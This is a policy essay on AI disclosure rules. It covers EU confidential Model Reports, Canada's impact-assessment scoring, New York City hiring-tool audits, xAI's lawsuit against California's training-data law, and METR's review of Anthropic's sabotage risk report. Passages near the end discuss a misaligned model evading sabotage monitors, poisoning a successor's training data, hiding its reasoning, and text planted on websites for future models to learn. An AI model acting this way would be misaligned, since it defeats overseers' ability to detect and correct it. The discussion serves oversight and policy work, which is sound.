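Confidentiality lets a regulator see evidence that a company could not responsibly publish. A sample from a biological weapons test might contain usable instructions, and a full account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help people defeat it. Tarn's plans for the next six months would also be useful to its rivals. A company may be more candid in a confidential report, because a watchdog cannot use its admissions against it the way the Midas Project used OpenAI's. But it still has a reason to hold back, because the AI Office can impose much larger fines than California can.

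But a store of full Model Reports would attract spies even more than the short summaries of internal risk that worried business groups in California.

Secrecy prevents most independent experts from checking a company's reasoning. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary under the code, has no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, although the code requires every signatory to define them. The confidential version may contain these tiers, so a reader of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI has fallen short of the code. The Midas Project also searched the GPT-6 Astra system card for OpenAI's estimate of the risk of losing control of the model and did not find it, though the AI Office should have that estimate.

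After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including one with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and ordinarily cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the code does not entitle evaluators to read the Model Report, so they may find that a model is dangerous without knowing that its developer told the AI Office otherwise.

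The regulator therefore has to do most of the checking. If a dozen developers each filed two new reports and two updates a year, the AI Office would receive 48 documents, or nearly one a week. Thirty-six people could probably read them all. Repeating even a few of the tests would take much more time, computing power and specialist knowledge, but unless the office repeats some, it has to rely mostly on the results the companies report.

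Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell make a similar complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They write that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Benifei thinks the office already has the legal powers but needs political backing, money and expertise. These critics put more emphasis on strengthening the regulator than on publishing the reports.

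Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, saw the shortage of officials as a reason to publish widely. Charnock and colleagues propose a mix of public summaries and confidential details, which is closer to the European design. But they specify what the public should learn about internal use, while the code lets companies judge how much of a summary is necessary. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find the same discretion in incident reporting, where companies now decide how, when and what to report.

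The EU could make more information public without giving up the benefits of confidentiality. Much of what outsiders used or looked for in the American cases was not dangerous to publish, such as test dates, the names of outside testers, risk tiers and lists of changed commitments. Companies already have to give the AI Office most of this. For example, Tarn's customers might want to know that it ran its hacking tests a month late, and publishing that fact would not help a criminal.

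## Impact assessments in Canada and hiring-tool audits in New York City

A developer's safety report contains little information about the visa office or personnel department that later uses AI on people. Two governments require such users to publish their own documents. Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to publish impact assessments that they write themselves. Employers in New York City that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a summary of an independent bias audit since 2023. Researchers have therefore had time to study the results of both requirements.

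### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's impact assessment requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client, so it includes software that only advises an official. It does not apply to private companies, systems still being tested, or independent bodies such as the Auditor General's office.

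The official responsible for the programme, normally an assistant deputy minister, must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it.

| Part | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what it covers |
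|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Why the department wants to automate; whether people could exploit the system |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do; who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain its outputs; whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income; whether they can be reversed |
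| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information; steps against bias |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, and when |
| Mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | Audit trails, ways to appeal, privacy safeguards |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

The system's score is its share of the 169 risk points. A score of up to 25% puts it at Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% at Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% at Level III (high) and above 75% at Level IV (very high). If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% of the raw risk score.

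A system with 98 risk points has a raw score of 58%, which is Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, or 79%, it gets no deduction. With 62 points, it passes the 80% mark and gets a 15% deduction, which lowers the risk score to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, and moves the system down to Level II.

The drop matters because the duties depend on the level. The duties described below come from the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists better transparency, testing and senior-level accountability among the changes. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

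| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or an article in a peer-reviewed journal | Same as Level II | At least two experts, or an article |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Notice to clients | None | A notice in plain language | A notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
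| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval before use | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

In the example, once a department reaches 62 mitigation points, it no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Lighter rules are arguably justified for a department with that many safeguards, but a human decision-maker is one of the strongest safeguards on the list, and the department scores itself.

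The weights also give slightly more points to the data questions than to the questions about effects on people. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and on the type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That combination is unlikely, but it would put the system at only Level II. Staff who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This denies credit for safeguards nobody can confirm, but it also means that a department can get a lower risk score by knowing less about its own system.

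At every level, the department must publish the final results on the government's open data portal, in English and French, before it starts using the system. Where the directive requires peer review, the department must also publish the review or a plain summary by then. Staff complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again shortly before launch, but the department only has to publish the second version, so Canadians usually don't see the answers until the system is built.

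### Reading the visa assessment

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a tool to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. The tool began in 2018 as a pilot on online applications from China, according to the department's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared the tool's published assessment with what applicants wrote about the visa system on Reddit.

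The department rated the tool at Level II. The tool sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether each of those applicants is admissible to Canada, and only officers refuse applications. The department also states that officers do not know the sorting rules or see the tool's analysis, so that neither can influence their decisions.

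In the peer review published with the assessment, reviewers from the National Research Council, a federal research body, describe the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. They recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

| Subject | What an outside expert could challenge | What an expert could not check |
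|---|---|---|
| Model | The choice of a decision tree, and the way staff trained it when refusals were rare in the data | Which facts about an applicant it uses, and where it draws the line between tiers |
| Bias | Whether a documented process for testing is enough | Much of the documentation behind that claim |
| Officers | Whether hiding the rules from officers really keeps them independent | How often officers override the tool |
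| Effects | The rating of "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms | How a tier affects an applicant's wait or chances |

The rating of "little to no impact" is probably the easiest part of the assessment to challenge. The department defends it partly by saying that the tool only triages and approves applications. But if the tool clears some applicants quickly, others may wait longer or face closer scrutiny. A tool that put one group in the slow tier more often could harm that group without refusing anyone. An expert could make this argument from the published assessment but would need results for different groups of applicants to show that this happens.

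The peer review dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* record says the review "does not cover all considerations" in the directive. The reviewers' approval of the method is also weak evidence about how the current models treat people, because the tool has since grown from a pilot on applications from one country into a system for all overseas applications, and the reviewers endorsed retraining its models every three months.

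Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Applicants compared waiting times to predict their own and guessed at how much money they needed to show. One woman wanted her parents to visit for the birth of her child and feared that a second refusal would hurt their later chances. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment fails to capture the burden of waiting. The posts are weak evidence about the tool, since only about 5% concerned visitor visas specifically and the writers could not know whether the tool had affected their cases. But the posts do suggest that the people most affected learn about the system from each other and get little help from the assessment.

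Some outsiders use these documents, including an immigration lawyer interviewed by the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. A lawyer may learn from the visa assessment that software was used in a client's case, and therefore know which records to request.

### How many assessments Canada has published

Departments were slow to publish assessments at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported, early in the scheme's history, that departments had filed only one assessment and that the defence department had skipped its own. By December 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven, according to its *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament. The World Privacy Forum counted 22 across the government in August 2024.

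Those numbers look small compared with the government's use of AI. In April 2024, when the portal had 18 assessments, the researcher Joanna Redden published a database of hundreds of federal AI projects. The government launched its own register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examined the 409 systems in it.

The gap does not measure the rate of non-compliance. The government told reporters for CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* that many of its AI systems make no decisions about individuals or businesses, so the directive does not cover them. The food inspection agency, for example, uses machine learning to keep track of nature. But departments make the initial decision about which of their systems the directive covers. An outsider who finds a system in the register but no assessment on the portal often cannot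 tell whether the department broke the directive or the directive did not apply.

There is less evidence on late publication. The immigration department published the visa assessment in January 2022, about four years after the pilot began. This did not necessarily breach the directive, because the pilot predates it. Nobody appears to have counted how many departments published their assessments after launch, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of release among the directive's challenges.

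A department can answer every question and still reveal little. Only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visa assessment asked for a written explanation, and most of the rest offered fixed choices. The 2025 update added more detailed questions and more room to explain answers.

### New York City's audit rule

New York City's rule goes further than Canada's in one respect, because employers cannot assess their own tools. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

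The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 36 ÷ 50 = 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, American employment regulators conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post the 0.72 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although federal discrimination law would still apply.

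*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, mostly ones that hire Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites. Researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Twenty-six employers replied, and their replies led to two more audits.

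| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The search also ended within five months of the start of enforcement, and employers of less educated workers may behave differently. Still, if trained students mostly failed to find an audit in half an hour, an ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better.

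### Why nobody can interpret the silence

The study does not show that 95% of these employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Two employers could therefore buy the same program and have different duties. An employer needs an audit if it gives the program's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives interviews and references 30% each. It doesn't need one if it gives the score and interviews 35% each and references 30%. Only the employer knows its own weights. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

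An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, or might use one that the law does not cover or that the employer wrongly believes is exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that do not.

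Outsiders can't work out the compliance rate from the posted audits because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Five audits per 100 employers would mean full compliance if the law covers only those five employers, 50% compliance if it covers ten, and 10% if it covers 50.

A missing hiring-tool audit in New York is much harder to interpret than Google's missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The public knew that Google had released the model, but outsiders cannot see whether a New York employer uses a hiring tool. Many employers that publish no audit have nothing to disclose, so job seekers cannot sensibly assume the worst of them. The economic argument that companies will disclose to avoid such suspicion therefore fails here.

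The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

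Employers have a motive to withhold bad results, because posting a ratio of 0.72, for example, gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's penalties, which reach at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. They omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

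*Null Compliance* recommends defining the covered tools by their purpose, so that any program that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, whatever weight the employer says it gives the score. It also recommends a public repository for the audits. With both changes, the city could at least compare a vendor's list of New York customers with the audits on file.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

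In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city's own staff had found one.

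These are possible breaches, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city. Still, the difference between 17 and one suggests that much of the problem lay in how the city checked for breaches. According to a summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city was relying on the employers it policed for the information it needed to find breaches.

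The city could not rely on complaints to find violations, because job seekers who do not know that a program rejected them have no reason to complain. The Comptroller also criticised how the city handled the complaints it received. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city agreed to adopt most of his recommendations. It can search for violations more actively without new legislation, but reducing employers' discretion would require changing the rules.

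Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer that uses a biased tool can therefore be liable whether or not it publishes anything about the tool.

### Who defines the harm, and who changes because of it

Scholars disagree about whether assessments like these are worth having. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors construct "impacts" by choosing measurable things to stand for the harms people experience, such as a missed birth or a lost job. An organisation that assesses itself will tend to choose measures it already understands and can manage, and these may differ greatly from the harms people suffer.

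Canada's visa assessment fits this description well. The department could treat the tool's effect on rights as minor because it counted the tool's refusals and gave little attention to how long applicants waited. Taking the choice of measure away from the assessor does not solve the problem by itself. New York City fixed the measure in its law, and an independent auditor applies it, but it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. The audit therefore does not show whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled applicants, or whether it picks good workers.

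One answer is to let the people affected help define the harms. San José, California, tested street cameras with software that companies had trained to detect potholes, illegal dumping, and tents and vehicles in which people were living. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how the research institute, where several of Metcalf's team worked, helped the city's privacy office design a process for community groups to respond to the pilot and influence its scope. A homeless resident would probably define the pilot's main impact differently from a road engineer. Consultation takes time, however, and somebody still has to decide what to do when residents disagree with the city or each other.

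Andrew Selbst, a law professor often counted among the critics, takes a more mixed view. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he identifies two goals for the assessments. The first is to make organisations consider social harm early, while they can still change the design. He expects companies' desire for profit and fear of liability to frustrate this in the short term. The second is to produce documents that lawmakers can learn from, which he thinks can succeed even if many companies don't fully comply. He also thinks assessments could, over time, help make the industry more accountable by changing its culture.

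New York's experience supports his worry about liability but weakens his hope for the documents. Lawmakers can still learn from partial compliance if the missing documents resemble the published ones. But if employers mainly withhold unfavorable audits, as the auditors' accounts suggest, lawmakers who read the published ones will think hiring tools are fairer than they are.

Defenders put more weight on what happens inside the organisation. They argue that an assessment can be useful even if hardly any outsider reads it, because staff have to find out what their system does, discuss it and perhaps decide against it. *Null Compliance* criticises New York's law but concludes that it is most likely to do good in this way. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools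 Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding the tools even though the city was barely enforcing the law.

This is evidence of a change in behaviour, but it comes from a few employers' own accounts, and the change may not help applicants. The law requires no audit of human recruiters, who may be more biased than the program they replace. An employer can also avoid the law by officially giving the score less weight while its recruiters still follow it.

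Canada could test the defenders' claim with little extra work by publishing both versions of the questionnaire that departments already complete, one at the start of design and one before launch. Outsiders could then see whether a department added an appeal process or dropped a risky use of data in between. Such changes would not prove that the questionnaire was the cause, but many identical pairs would be strong evidence that it caused no changes. The visa tool does not show whether the claim is true, because the department defended its simple, explainable model in reply to a review that predates the directive.

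### Europe's delayed assessment and Colorado's law

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe whom it will affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must send the results to a national regulator. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database, except for police and migration systems. The public would therefore not see even a summary for a European version of Canada's visa tool.

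*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report for a Spanish consumer federation, calls for affected people to take part in the act's rights assessments and for enough transparency to support enforcement. On 29 June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to amendments that postpone the act's rules for high-risk systems (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For most systems that need a rights assessment, the rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026.

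Colorado extended the idea to private companies in 2024 with SB 24-205. As passed, the law required businesses that use AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, to assess each system at least once a year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The attorney general could demand the assessments, but the public would get only a general statement on the company's website. In 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 while they argued over how far to narrow the law, so it has no enforcement record comparable to New York's. Laws like Colorado's also raise the constitutional question of how far a state may compel a private company to write about the harm it might do. Canada's directive avoids this question because it binds only the government's own departments.

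## xAI's lawsuit against California: free speech and trade secrets as limits on disclosure

On 29 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The judges' reasoning could also apply to compulsory safety reports and impact assessments.

### What the law demands

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, and applies to systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law, unlike SB 53, has no size threshold. It exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence.

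The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers 12 topics:

- **Origin:** who owns or supplied the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected and when the developer first used it
- **Content:** the types and number of data points (a range will do), and whether the data includes copyrighted or other protected material, personal information, aggregate consumer information or synthetic data
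- **Use:** how the data serves the system's purpose, and how and why the developer cleaned it.

The summaries published so far are vague. OpenAI lists broad categories such as public material, data from partners, and information from users, and xAI's summary is similar. An illustrator could not tell from either whether her drawings had been used to train a model.

### The trade-secret claim

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the fullest account of xAI's case. In American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner tries to keep it secret. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. For example, many developers train on court websites, but one that finds a less obvious source of legal documents has an advantage until its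 rivals learn about it.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protects trade secrets. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, and California offers no payment. AB 2013 also gives companies no way to mark information as confidential. xAI also cites a 2002 federal appeals court ruling against a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients.

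The takings claim is stronger for xAI's early models than for its recent ones. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, before legislators introduced the bill. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor signed the bill, so it could hardly have expected the law to exempt their data. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking of data that the company submitted after it knew officials might disclose it.

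The law firm Goodwin points out that the claim also depends on how much detail California wants. If "public internet data" is a sufficient answer, xAI loses no trade secrets by giving it. xAI has already posted a summary that it says reveals no trade secrets, but it fears the state will call it inadequate.

### The compelled-speech claim

The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, including about facts. In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of the money had reached charity. xAI argues that AB 2013 likewise forces it to make unwanted statements.

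xAI also argues that the law favours some viewpoints over others. A legislative analysis says that openness about training data will help people find and reduce bias, and xAI infers from this that California wants to influence models' output by exposing their training data. xAI also denies that the summaries help consumers because, it says, consumers care about how well a model performs and can read about that in its model card. It argues that only rivals have the expertise to use a description of the data.

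xAI's third claim is that the law is too vague to obey, since a company cannot tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

### Three legal tests

Much depends on which test the judges apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three.

| Test | What it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
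| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Most disclosure laws pass the first test, but few laws of any kind pass the third. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this.

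Judges disagree about how broadly that case applies. Some would apply it only to rules that correct misleading advertisements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied it more widely, including to a rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. But since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to treat abortion as an "uncontroversial" subject, companies have had more success arguing that a required statement is controversial.

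### The state's reply

California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state argues that they give buyers facts they can use to compare products. It also says xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed a supporting brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summary to an ingredient label and list other disclosures that courts have upheld, such as the country of origin on meat. They argue that xAI's preference for silence makes no difference, because a tobacco company has no commercial reason to mention health risks either. They also describe buyers who need the information. For example, a hospital might want to know that a diagnostic model was trained only on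 data from older patients, because the model could miss disease in younger ones.

AI researchers who also support the law warn in a brief that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination" from outsiders, where a model has already seen the test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply lenient review to any law that promotes accurate information about products.

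The ingredient label is a good comparison for xAI's free speech claim. *Riley* helps xAI less than it seems to, because the Court treated charitable fundraising as fully protected speech rather than commerce. The label comparison is weaker for the trade secret claim. A food label lists ingredients without giving the recipe, and Massachusetts lost its case over cigarettes even though it asked about ingredients.

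Vague summaries weaken both sides' arguments. A company that writes only "public internet data" reveals little that could be a trade secret, but it also gives a hospital little useful information. If California requires enough detail to help the hospital, xAI's trade-secret claim becomes stronger.

### What the courts have decided

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. Long extracts from his order appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

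Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under that test, but not a likelihood. He wanted more evidence on whether the summaries help consumers and whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary.

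The judge also rejected the vagueness claim for now, because the 12 topics explain what "high-level summary" means. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that he accepted that training data could qualify as a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its own to be distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI must describe its secrets well enough to prove they exist, although a court can let it do so under seal.

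xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

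The court's reasoning may matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* notes that if the judges apply strict scrutiny and xAI wins, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk. A win on trade secrets or vagueness would probably endanger fewer laws.

The Supreme Court may also change the rules. Bernal relied partly on a Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an Oregon law on reporting drug prices, and the drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's view, which it does for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it gets each term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech Law*).

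### Facts, policies and opinions

In two decisions in 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports that California had demanded from technology companies.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges accepted that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech. But to report on the state's categories, a company would have to reveal its opinions, for example on whether a post quoting campus protesters was hate speech. The judges held that these opinions were not commercial speech and blocked the reporting requirement.

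In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, an industry group challenged a law on children's online safety. The law required companies to assess whether a new service that children were likely to use could expose them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk before launch. The judges blocked this requirement too, because it made companies "opine on" harm to children. Companies would have had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, but the law kept the assessments from the public. Confidentiality therefore does not protect a reporting rule from a free-speech challenge.

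Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about products and to avoid making companies judge contested issues in the government's terms.

### Which AI disclosures are most exposed

No court appears to have applied these decisions to a safety framework, a system card or an AI impact assessment, so the ratings below are inferences.

| Required statement | Example | Exposure to a free-speech challenge |
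|---|---|---|
| Training-data list | "We licensed 2 million news articles in 2024" | Low |
| Evaluation result | "The model completed 12 of 20 simulated attacks" | Low for the score, higher for what it means |
| Forecast of catastrophic risk | "The risk that this model contributes to mass deaths is low" | High |

The training-data list consists of facts about a product, but it is the most vulnerable of the three to a trade-secret claim. An evaluation result is also a fact if the law only requires the developer to report tests it has run. The free-speech risk grows when the law requires an interpretation, such as whether a score of 12 out of 20 makes the model dangerous.

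A forecast of catastrophic risk resembles the assessments in *NetChoice*. The developer must give an opinion about future harm, on a subject experts disagree about, and in California it must use the state's definition of catastrophe. The forecast is also harder to connect to a sale, because most of the possible victims are not customers.

California would still have good replies. The companies in *NetChoice* had to judge which online content might harm children and plan how to limit children's exposure to it, whereas developers can make forecasts about weapons or hacking without policing anyone's speech. SB 53 also requires developers to summarise their own assessments in their own words. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have, so a carefully drafted rule might survive even strict scrutiny.

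The three kinds of document would probably fare differently under a free speech challenge. A safety framework is largely a statement of company policy, like the terms of service in *X Corp.*, and is vulnerable mainly where the state makes a company take a position it would otherwise avoid. A system card mixes scores with judgements. An impact assessment that a private company must write, as under Colorado's 2024 law, is closest to *NetChoice*. New York City's hiring audits look safer because the impact ratios they report are calculated by arithmetic.

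If legislators asked only for facts, outsiders would get test dates and scores but might lose what the developer concluded from them. The Midas Project's second complaint against OpenAI was about a missing conclusion of this kind, the risk tier for loss of control.

### What companies may withhold, and who can check

AB 2013 has no redaction procedure, so a company protects its secrets by keeping the summary general. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed. In Europe, developers give the full report to the regulator.

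A reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. California's attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted original in an investigation, but someone would first need a reason to be suspicious.

Under Oregon's drug-pricing law, manufacturers report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret, so someone outside the company sees even what is withheld from the public. Judges in copyright cases against AI developers have instead issued protective orders that let the other side examine training data without making it public.

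Spot checks would take less work than reviewing every redaction. Suppose Tarn redacts 40 passages in a report and has no good reason for four of them. An official who examined ten at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four.

### When publication would help an attacker

A safety detail is dangerous to publish if an attacker can act on it before the developer can fix the problem. Tarn could safely report that its filter stops 97% of requests for help with hacking. At least until it repairs the filter, it should not report that the other 3% get through because the filter fails on requests in a particular language. Similarly, software companies usually wait until a fix is ready before they announce a security flaw.

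Developers cannot quickly fix some weaknesses. If people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot repair their copies. A description of how monitors detect sabotage could help a misaligned model evade those monitors for as long as the developer uses the same method. Even a list of training data carries some risk if it is very precise, because someone who knows which websites a developer copies can plant text there for the next model to learn.

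These reasons justify withholding how an attack or a defence works, but they rarely justify withholding the fact that a safeguard failed. Delaying publication is often enough, and a rule could require a company that cites security to say when it expects to publish the withheld passage.

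## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: checking the work behind the documents

A company that keeps evidence out of a public document can still show it to an outside expert. Since October 2025 Anthropic has shown METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much of the evidence behind its risk reports, and METR has published its opinion of those reports. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators to work in their offices.

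### The first review

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might tamper with its successor's training data. The report concluded that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible".

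They relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4. It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially ones that took more than tens of minutes. It could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's staff read the report without its redactions. They also read a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a higher threshold for autonomy. They interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic also answered a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its own judgement to depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

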